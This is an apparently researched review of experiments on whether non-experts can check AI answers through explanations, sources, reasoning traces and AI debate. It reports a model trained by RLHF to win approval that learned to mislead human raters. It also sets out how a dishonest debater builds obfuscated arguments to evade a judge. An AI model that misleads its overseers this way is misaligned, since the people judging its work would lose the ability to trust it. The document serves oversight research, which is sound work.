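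| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers. Even in the condition where people were best at rejecting wrong answers, they accepted more than two-thirds of them.

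One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Only 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people clicked. The researchers also found that all the sources were real and relevant, and that they were mostly accurate, which users can't always expect.

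Even sources that people didn't open affected how they felt about an answer. Some participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible and that missing sources were a warning sign. A reader who thinks this way is treating the presence of links as evidence that the answer can be trusted.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted an AI fact-checking system more used the underlying evidence less, although the relationship was weak, with trust accounting for about 8% of the variation. One participant wrote that they had to check the system's claims because they did not trust it. Checking less when trust is high is a sensible way for people to save effort if their trust matches the system's accuracy. But if a system is usually right and writes well, its rare mistakes will reach readers who have stopped checking.

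People seem to use evidence when they have it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants judging claims said they relied on the evidence more than on any other information. But the researchers had not identified the sources, so some participants guessed at their quality, and some found evidence more credible because it contained statistics. Anyone can include a statistic, so including one doesn't show that the evidence is good.

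A contradiction is easier for a layperson to use, because the reader doesn't need to know which statement is false. Kim and colleagues had used ChatGPT to generate Theta's explanations, and three of the 12 for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanations were contradictory, but they still accepted 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent. This comparison is rough, because only three questions had contradictory explanations and those questions may have differed in other ways.

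### Three checks on a citation

Suppose the medical rationale had linked its 95% figure to a published trial. A reader could then ask whether the trial exists, whether the paper reports that figure, and whether the figure is right.

Almost anyone can first check that a cited source exists by opening the link or looking up the title. This check is useful because language models sometimes invent references. Kim and colleagues cite a case study in which Alkaissi and McFarlane found that ChatGPT had produced fake medical sources.

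A cited source may exist but not support the sentence that cites it. Kim and colleagues also cite a human evaluation by Liu and colleagues, which found that unsupported statements and inaccurate sources were common in answers from popular AI search engines. Both findings concern systems from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often current systems make these errors.

A non-expert can often do this second check by comparing the rationale with its source, if the rationale quotes the relevant sentence or gives the page. This is harder when the source is technical. If the trial reports a "sensitivity" of 95%, for example, the patient has to know that this means the test detects 95% of people who are ill. She may also have to read the rest of the paper to see whether the researchers qualified the figure.

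She usually cannot do the third check, because she would have to judge the trial itself. The paper's references would lead her to more claims she cannot test, since, as Hardwig observed, most footnotes are themselves appeals to authority. She can still look for the kinds of evidence Goldman listed, such as who paid for the trial and whether an independent team found the same thing.

People who searched for false news often found real pages that made the claim in question. They could have confirmed that the page existed and that it made the claim, and the claim would still have been false. Even a correct figure from an excellent trial could mislead the patient if the people in the trial were unlike her.

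## Do rationales help non-experts tell right answers from wrong ones?

A patient who cannot test the premises of a rationale might still judge the answer better after reading it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argued that an AI system's explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the system's answer. Much of the research on explainable AI has instead tried to show people how a system reached its answer, for instance by listing the factors that influenced it most. Fok and Weld thought a faithful account of the system's reasoning could help developers debug the system, but was largely irrelevant to someone deciding whether a particular answer is right.

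### A path through a maze

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI system says whether there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and highlights one if it says yes. A person can then follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, instead of having to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. Fok and Weld compared the route to a certificate for an NP problem, and the comparison is fair because anyone can apply the same simple test to the line.

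As with other certificates, a bad route does not prove that no good one exists. Fok and Weld also imagined a maze with three exits, where the system says which is nearest. They conjectured that highlighting the route to that exit would help very little, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, because the person could compare the lengths. To rely on that comparison, the person would have to trust the system to have found the shortest routes, because a highlighted route proves that a route of that length exists, but not that there is no shorter one.

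The same kind of explanation can let a reader verify one answer but not another. If a system says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at once. Fok and Weld contrasted this with a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A system that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight real words of praise, and a reader who looks only at the highlights will see nothing wrong.

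To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI system's answer. They judged that it did in five, and in all five, people working with the system did better than either the people or the system alone. The combination beat both in three of the other 24, but in those three it also did so when people saw only the system's answer and a confidence score.

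This is suggestive, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were public, and gave no precise test that others could apply to a new explanation in advance. Rationales for multiple-choice questions, for example, appear in both groups. Beating both partners is also a demanding standard. If a system is right 95% of the time, an explanation could give readers some information about which answers are wrong without raising the combined score above 95%. Hit rates and false acceptance rates are a better test of whether explanations contain such information.

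Fok and Weld also cited a 1986 study by Laughlin and Ellis, which found that a group working on a mathematical problem needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that person could demonstrate it to the others. For the demonstration to succeed, the members who could not solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. Everyone knows what counts as a route through a maze, but a patient may not know enough to recognise a good argument about a medical test.

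A non-expert who rejects an answer also has nothing to put in its place. By contrast, someone who spots a bad route through a maze can solve the maze themselves, which is how a person and a fallible system can do better together than either does alone.

### Exam problems that the readers couldn't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested rationales on non-experts. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of highly selective engineering colleges. The participants had studied these subjects, but few could have solved problems this hard.

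Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random for each person. For each problem, participants first said whether they could solve it, then judged whether the AI's answer was correct. They were paid $3 for taking part and 25 cents for each correct judgement.

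The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- Answer only: participants saw the problem and the AI's answer.
- Reasoning trace: they also saw the full text that DeepSeek R1 had generated before answering.
- Reasoning summary: they saw a short summary of that text, which another model had written.
- One-sided explanation: a third model, DeepSeek V3, explained why the answer was correct. It had instructions to do this even when the answer was wrong.
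- Two-sided explanation: DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

One of the problems asks for the value of an integral, and the AI's answer, π²/4 − 2, is right. The reasoning trace includes every step, interrupted several times by doubts about the work. The summary mentions the main trick and then gives the result "after performing the necessary calculations", so a reader has no calculation to check. The second half of the two-sided explanation lists mistakes that would have led to other answers, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for part of the integral. The AI made none of these mistakes, but a reader who cannot integrate can't easily tell.

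The table gives the results as percentages, with discrimination in percentage points.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

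Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not fit this well, because people told right answers from wrong ones better with every kind of explanation than with none, and did as well with reasoning traces as with two-sided explanations.

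The description best fits the one-sided explanations, since readers who saw them accepted more right answers and also slightly more wrong ones. Readers who saw reasoning traces accepted many more right answers than those who saw the answer alone, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. If the traces had merely been persuasive, readers should have accepted more wrong answers too.

The researchers also measured false trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But it was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four conditions. In a footnote, they acknowledge that it was highest without an explanation, and suggest that the participants who saw only the answer knew too little to judge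 it. If so, the explanations gave the other participants something useful.

These differences could be due to chance, because each acceptance rate in the table comes from only 96 to 100 judgements. Discrimination was about 15 points higher with a reasoning trace than with the answer alone, but the margin of error is roughly 19 points either way. With all four kinds of explanation pooled, readers accepted 71% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. That puts discrimination 12 points above the answer-only condition, with a margin of about 15. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made several of the judgements. The experiment was too small to tell whether explanations helped these readers a lot or not at all.

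The appendix contains significance tests, but every one of them compares another condition with the two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues did not test whether people did better with reasoning traces than with the answer alone. Two of the tests on people's judgements gave a significant result:

- The odds of judging an answer correctly were 28% lower with the answer alone than with a two-sided explanation (p = 0.032).
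- The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 73% higher with a one-sided explanation than with a two-sided one (p = 0.017).

Neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for the twelve such tests in the table. The appendix repeats the two comparisons using a simpler method, and those confidence intervals include the possibility of no difference. Two-sided explanations were also up to twice as long as one-sided ones, because the researchers allowed 250 words for each side. Any advantage they have may come partly from the extra material or the extra time people spent reading it.

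### How much the reader already knows

In the experiment, participants' expertise varied by problem. Some said they knew the answer immediately and had to give it before they saw the AI's. Others thought they might solve the problem with more time, and the rest said they could not solve it. The table shows the share of judgements that were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| What participants saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
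|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Knowledge made a bigger difference than any explanation. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution were right 80% of the time, while the other two groups did slightly worse than guessing. For people who could not solve the problem, the best explanation raised accuracy by 12 points, but about four in ten of their judgements were still wrong.

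Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who are unsure of their own ability. That fits the results for people who thought they might solve the problem with time. But people who said they could not solve it did slightly better with the reasoning trace. They scored higher and had less false trust (43.9%, compared with 45.9% with two-sided explanations), though the difference is too small to mean much.

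Explanations may even have hurt people who knew the answer, since their scores were lowest with traces and two-sided explanations. The researchers do not report how many judgements each score is based on, but some groups were probably tiny. The scores of 61.5% and 76.9%, for example, match 8 and 10 correct judgements out of 13.

The scores also depend on the fact that half of the AI's answers were wrong, which the researchers arranged so that people would have a reason to read carefully. Current systems are right much more often on many kinds of question. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right, and that readers with reasoning traces accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment:

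- Of the 950 right answers, they accept about 712 and reject 238.
- Of the 50 wrong answers, they accept 27 and reject 23.

About 96% of the accepted answers are then right, slightly better than 95%. But about 91% of the rejected answers are right too, so a reader who acted on these verdicts would discard about ten right answers for every wrong one they avoided. People who knew that the system was usually right would probably reject fewer answers, which would save many of the right ones but also let through more of the wrong ones.

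### Finding mistakes in simple arithmetic

People do much better when they have all the knowledge they need. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 American undergraduates to check solutions to grade-school word problems. One problem was to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with tiles six inches across. The floor measures 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50. Someone who multiplied 60 inches by 120 inches and forgot to convert to feet would get 7,200.

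The students saw solutions of four to seven steps in one of four formats. One was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and included a summary of the problem. The first of these showed the text one step at a time, with colours linking each number to where it appeared in the problem. The second looked like a short computer program, and the third was a graph that connected each quantity to the ones used to calculate it. Students judged whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it was not, said which step was wrong.

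| Format | Correct verdicts | Located the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text in steps, with colours | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time without reading anything would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any format. The overall score is also a poor measure of how often students accepted sound solutions. Students could score 85.6% by accepting every sound solution and catching 84% of the flawed ones, or by rejecting every sound solution and catching 95% of the flawed ones.

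Locating the wrong step is a better measure, because always answering "incorrect" does not help with that. Guessing at random would find the wrong step between 14% and 25% of the time, depending on the length of the solution, and students in every format did far better than that. Students using each interactive format also did significantly better than those reading ordinary text. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for verdicts, locating errors and response times, which is almost certainly a mistake, but the results of its pairwise comparisons between formats differ from one another, as they should.

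The graph readers were no slower than the others. They averaged 58 seconds per solution, compared with 65 for ordinary text, but the difference was not significant. Each interactive format changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the graph itself rather than the colours or the summary.

These results fit Fok and Weld's argument. For an undergraduate, a solution to one of these problems is close to a certificate, because they can check each step by doing the arithmetic and comparing the numbers with those in the problem. Almost all the students could have solved the problems unaided, so they don't count as non-experts. Yet those who read ordinary text failed to find the wrong step about a third of the time. The graph made the steps easier to follow, but it could not have given readers an unfamiliar theorem or a missing illness rate.

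The mistakes were also artificial. Zhou and colleagues used solutions into which other researchers had inserted errors of nine types, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or an invented fact. A capable model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) used problems from the same collection but kept the model's own mistakes. The model, Llama 3.3, solved about 95% of the problems correctly, so its wrong answers came from the few that were difficult for it. Each participant checked two right answers and two wrong ones. Schröppel excluded 42 of the 122 participants for failing attention checks or for repeatedly copying text, a possible sign of using outside tools.

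Of the remaining 80, 43 read ordinary step-by-step text, and 37 read a version that Schröppel had designed to be easier to check. Each step in this version had a goal, premises and a result, and included everything a reader needed to judge it separately. Readers could click on a premise to see which earlier steps it depended on.

Participants rated the new format as significantly more useful and easier to use than ordinary text, but they did not judge the answers more accurately. They were right 62% of the time with the new format and 68% with ordinary text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because half of the answers were right, these scores correspond to discrimination of about 24 and 36 points. Of the 37 people with the new format, 13 recognised either of the two wrong answers as wrong, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary text.

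Schröppel suggests that length may have offset the benefits. The model had to repeat a lot of context to make each step complete, and its responses were about three times as long. Readers may check each part of a longer rationale less carefully. Zhou and colleagues changed only how they presented the content, which may be why their formats helped and Schröppel's did not. But the two experiments also differed in their participants and in the kinds of mistake, so this explanation is only a guess.

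### When a convincing explanation is wrong

Schröppel's participants preferred a format that did not help them, and Palod and colleagues found a similar gap between how helpful people thought an explanation was and how well they judged the answer. After each judgement, the researchers asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet the model that wrote the one-sided explanations had seen only the problem and DeepSeek R1's answer, not how R1 had reached it.

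People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (56% versus 67%). Palod and colleagues infer that convincing explanations make people worse at noticing mistakes. But the verdicts may instead have influenced the helpfulness ratings, because participants gave their verdict first, and someone who had just rejected an answer might say that the reasoning behind it had not helped.

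In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims. People who read a language model's explanation were faster than people who read search results and about as accurate. But they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong, so their accuracy depended on how often the model was right.

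Si and colleagues also tried showing people the model's reasons for thinking the claim true alongside its reasons for thinking it false. This reduced over-reliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with search results. In the exam experiment, people who read similar two-sided explanations accepted the smallest share of wrong answers. Two experiments on quite different tasks therefore suggest that two-sided explanations reduce over-reliance, though the later one is weak evidence by itself. The experiment by Kim and colleagues also fits the pattern of over-reliance, because explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

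The experiments so far used whatever explanations the model gave. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) examined what happens when developers train a model to win people's approval. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, or programs it had written, and compared their judgements before and after the model went through RLHF. The training made people more likely to approve of the model's work, but the work did not become more accurate. The rate at which people accepted incorrect work rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

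Training rewarded the model for outputs that looked right, and on hard tasks a convincing wrong answer could earn as much reward as a correct one. Nobody had instructed the model to mislead. People with more time might have caught more of the mistakes. Wen and colleagues also tested only two tasks, with models that are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

Palod and colleagues suspect that the same kind of training partly explains why their one-sided explanations were persuasive. They cite later work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), who found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more likely to agree with users. The exam experiment can't test this because it didn't compare explanations from the same model before and after such training.

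Wen and colleagues' result is a practical problem for developers who use human approval as a training signal. A developer might measure how often raters accept wrong answers, find the rate tolerable and begin training. But training can change the wrong answers that raters see, so by the end raters may accept them much more often than the developer measured at the start.

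## Can an opponent who points out errors make checking easy again?

Even if people struggle to check a whole rationale, one could argue that they don't need to. A second AI system could read the rationale and name one flaw, and the person would only have to judge whether that flaw is real. Christiano argued along these lines when he said that a correct claim about a security flaw is usually easy to confirm. Training would also reward this opponent for exposing mistakes, which gives it a reason to find the convincing ones that a system rewarded for human approval can benefit from making.

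In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first system defends the function by tracing what it does step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, which calls a function from a software library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

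### How a debate works

This method is called debate, and it comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things.
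5. That system wins and the other loses, so neither gains by helping its opponent.

In their example, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one system predicts that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

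Each reply contests one point, so the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the judge never sees a full comparison of the beaches, prices and weather. Irving and colleagues compared this with the board game Go. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and the result is evidence of which professional played better.

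In debate, each system reads what its opponent has said and tries to defeat it. In the exam experiment's two-sided explanations, by contrast, one model wrote both halves, and neither half contained a reply to the other. Irving and colleagues' central claim was that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth. The researchers said only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

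The systems need to debate only during training. Afterwards a user can just read the answer, and its quality depends on how well other people judged the debates.

### What an efficient judge could decide

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised debate. They replaced the human judge with an efficient algorithm, H, and asked which questions it could settle with different amounts of help:

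- If H works alone, it can answer the problems in P.
- If one system supplies a certificate for H to check, it can answer the problems in NP.
- If Alice makes a statement and Bob replies, the answer is "yes" when Alice has some statement that H accepts whatever Bob says.
- If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, H can answer every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

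With many turns, the answer is "yes" when

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and Bob chooses the others.

An ideal debate can settle any question in PSPACE, which contains co-NP as well as NP, so it can settle a claim that there is no flaw. Alice says there is none, and Bob has to name one. If Bob always finds a flaw when one exists, his failure to name one proves that there is none.

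Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. There are 25 primes from 1 to 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
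|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge confirms that Alice's counts add up at each split, then checks whether 91 is prime. Alice loses because 91 = 7 × 13. Each extra split doubles the range a debate can cover, so 30 splits are enough for all the numbers up to a billion.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Bob has to know which half contains the false count, which could mean counting the primes himself. Irving and colleagues allowed both debaters unlimited computing power. The judge must also be right about the last claim, and any part of the evidence that the debaters show the judge must be genuine. For example, two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and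 wrote that debate with human judges would need extensive testing.

### When nobody can find the wrong step

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found many ways to avoid losing, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which would not know what had been said since.

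Researchers could not find a rule to stop what they called obfuscated arguments. In these arguments, both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know some step is wrong, but neither can tell which one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. An efficient test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. To argue that it is prime, a dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but may have to factor the number to say which.

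The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side. The honest debater's argument includes a proof that the primality test works, and the dishonest debater can say this proof has a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would make debate fail in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof. In their physics debates, they saw no comparable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

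They also described how to construct such arguments. A debater with a false answer picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. This repeats until the debater is either defending something true or has built up enough false assumptions to support the false answer easily.

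The judge can't reliably find an error in a long argument by checking a few steps. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will find the bad one only 1% of the time. To have an even chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 500. A sound argument of the same length passes every check, so a judge who checks only ten steps can barely tell the two apart.

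Bob's silence is therefore much weaker evidence once he has limited computing power. He may have named no flaw because there isn't one, or because he couldn't find it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with efficient debaters, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a class similar to NP in which the verifier may use randomness. Exceptions include arguments short enough to search and arguments that fail only if many of their steps are wrong.

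### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater can always win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant, so people could supervise the drafting of a long contract by judging a fixed number of its sentences.

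This version assumes that human judgement gives the same answer every time, but another version allows people to disagree. In one example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She must estimate what share of people would agree that the study has this flaw, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

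The number of human judgements needed in this version depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to those judgements. If the chance of a "yes" to each question put to people changes by at most one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" at the end changes by at most K points. The number of judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published protocol requires millions of judgements on the disputed step. Researchers rarely try to minimise the constants in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer.

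Both versions assume Alice can produce a complete argument that people could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this argument may be far too long to write out, even when an AI system's own reasoning is short. The debaters must also predict accurately how people would judge each step, and those judgements are the guarantee's standard of correctness. If most raters wrongly think the caffeine study is flawed, Alice wins by predicting their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed fallible human judgement as an open problem.

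### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol from the 2025 paper, Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The protocol does not require Alice to write out everything or Bob to find the flaw. Alice gains points when she correctly says that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and she gains more when his error is larger.

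Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice has to guess which one is false and will usually pick a true one, so Bob's estimate for it is off by 25 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate is off by only about 6 points, and in the round after that by less than 2, so an obfuscated argument gains her very little.

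Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- Completeness: if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable argument, she can earn a positive average score against any opponent.
- Soundness: whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob keeps her average score close to, or below, what she earns by answering the original question correctly.

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims cause only small errors in its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is fairly small. The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. If a conclusion instead needs all of 20 subclaims to be true, ρ is 20, and a 1% chance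 of error in each could add up to 20%.

Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is too delicate. The protocol has to reject such arguments because it can't distinguish sound ones from obfuscated ones. This is a reasonable tradeoff for safety, but it especially affects proofs and other arguments in which a single bad step ruins the conclusion.

Soundness also requires Bob's strategy to use more computation than Alice's, by a factor that includes 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This term is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each split must have few subclaims. The theorem shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists, so developers would still have to train a system that finds it.

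Experts can easily miss a bad step, as happened in the paper itself. An earlier version defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

Other theorists are trying to do without the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single system answers a judge who can consult human judgement. None of these proofs shows whether a person will judge the last claim correctly, so we need experiments.

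### Stories that the judges could read

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The workers had 90 seconds with each story, too little time to read it properly. Some also saw short passages that professional writers had chosen to support each answer, and others saw these passages and an argument for each answer.

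The selected passages made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. About a quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because the writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the other's mistakes.

A follow-up paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), tested this by adding a counter-argument to each side. The researchers also chose the 16 best judges from a pool of 32 and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and the selected passages, and 72.2% when they also had both rounds of arguments, which was not a significant difference. The arguments still made no significant difference when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

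### Stories that the judges could not read

Two later experiments used the same collection of stories but hid them from the judges. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and software marked the quotations that matched the text.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) compared human debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer. The researchers had the consultant argue for the right answer half the time, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

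*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, using other models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This suggests that an opponent can counter the effect Wen and colleagues found when they trained a single model to win approval. But these judges were models, so we can't assume people would respond the same way.

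The most important difference from the experiments by Parrish and colleagues is probably what the judges could see. Parrish's judges had the story and the most relevant passages even without a debate, so they already did well. Without a debate, Khan's judges had almost no information, and their 60% accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Any genuine quotation told them something new, so some of the 28-point gain may come from seeing parts of the story rather than from the debaters arguing against each other.

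A verified quotation also has some of the advantages of a certificate. A debater can't invent a quotation, because the software checks it against the text. If a debater quotes a sentence out of context, the opponent can quote the next one. The judge can understand both, since anyone who reads English can follow a short story.

Michael's comparison also set a different standard. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a poor guide, and may be easier to outperform than a judge with the text and no advice. Debates can also include more rounds or let the judge ask questions, although Khan and colleagues found that taking part made little difference to human judges' accuracy.

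The judges in these experiments hadn't read a text, whereas non-experts lack knowledge of the subject. Someone who hasn't read a story can still understand a line quoted from it, but a patient may be unable to judge a medical trial even after reading the full report. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) warns that success on tasks where researchers have artificially limited the information may not carry over to harder, more realistic tasks.

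### Science and technology without a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to this situation. The researchers collected 507 judgements from non-experts on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each made three statements of up to 100 words, and neither had a private text to quote from.

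Judges chose between two statements before and after either reading a debate or questioning a single consultant. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general subject. Accuracy rose significantly among those who read a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but the judges still weren't very accurate. The percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after, and a group guessing at random could easily get 53 right. The debate group also started about ten percentage points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. After the exchange, it was about nine points ahead, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 15 points.

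Two findings suggest how to get more accurate judgements from such judges. Carro and colleagues pooled people who had read debates on their own with those who went on to discuss them in groups, and 61.3% were right after the debate. Among those who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right, although only about a quarter of judgements met that threshold. Combining several people's votes also helped, raising accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Group discussion after the debate made almost no difference.

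| Experiment | Could judges read the source? | Comparison | Right in the comparison | Right with debate |
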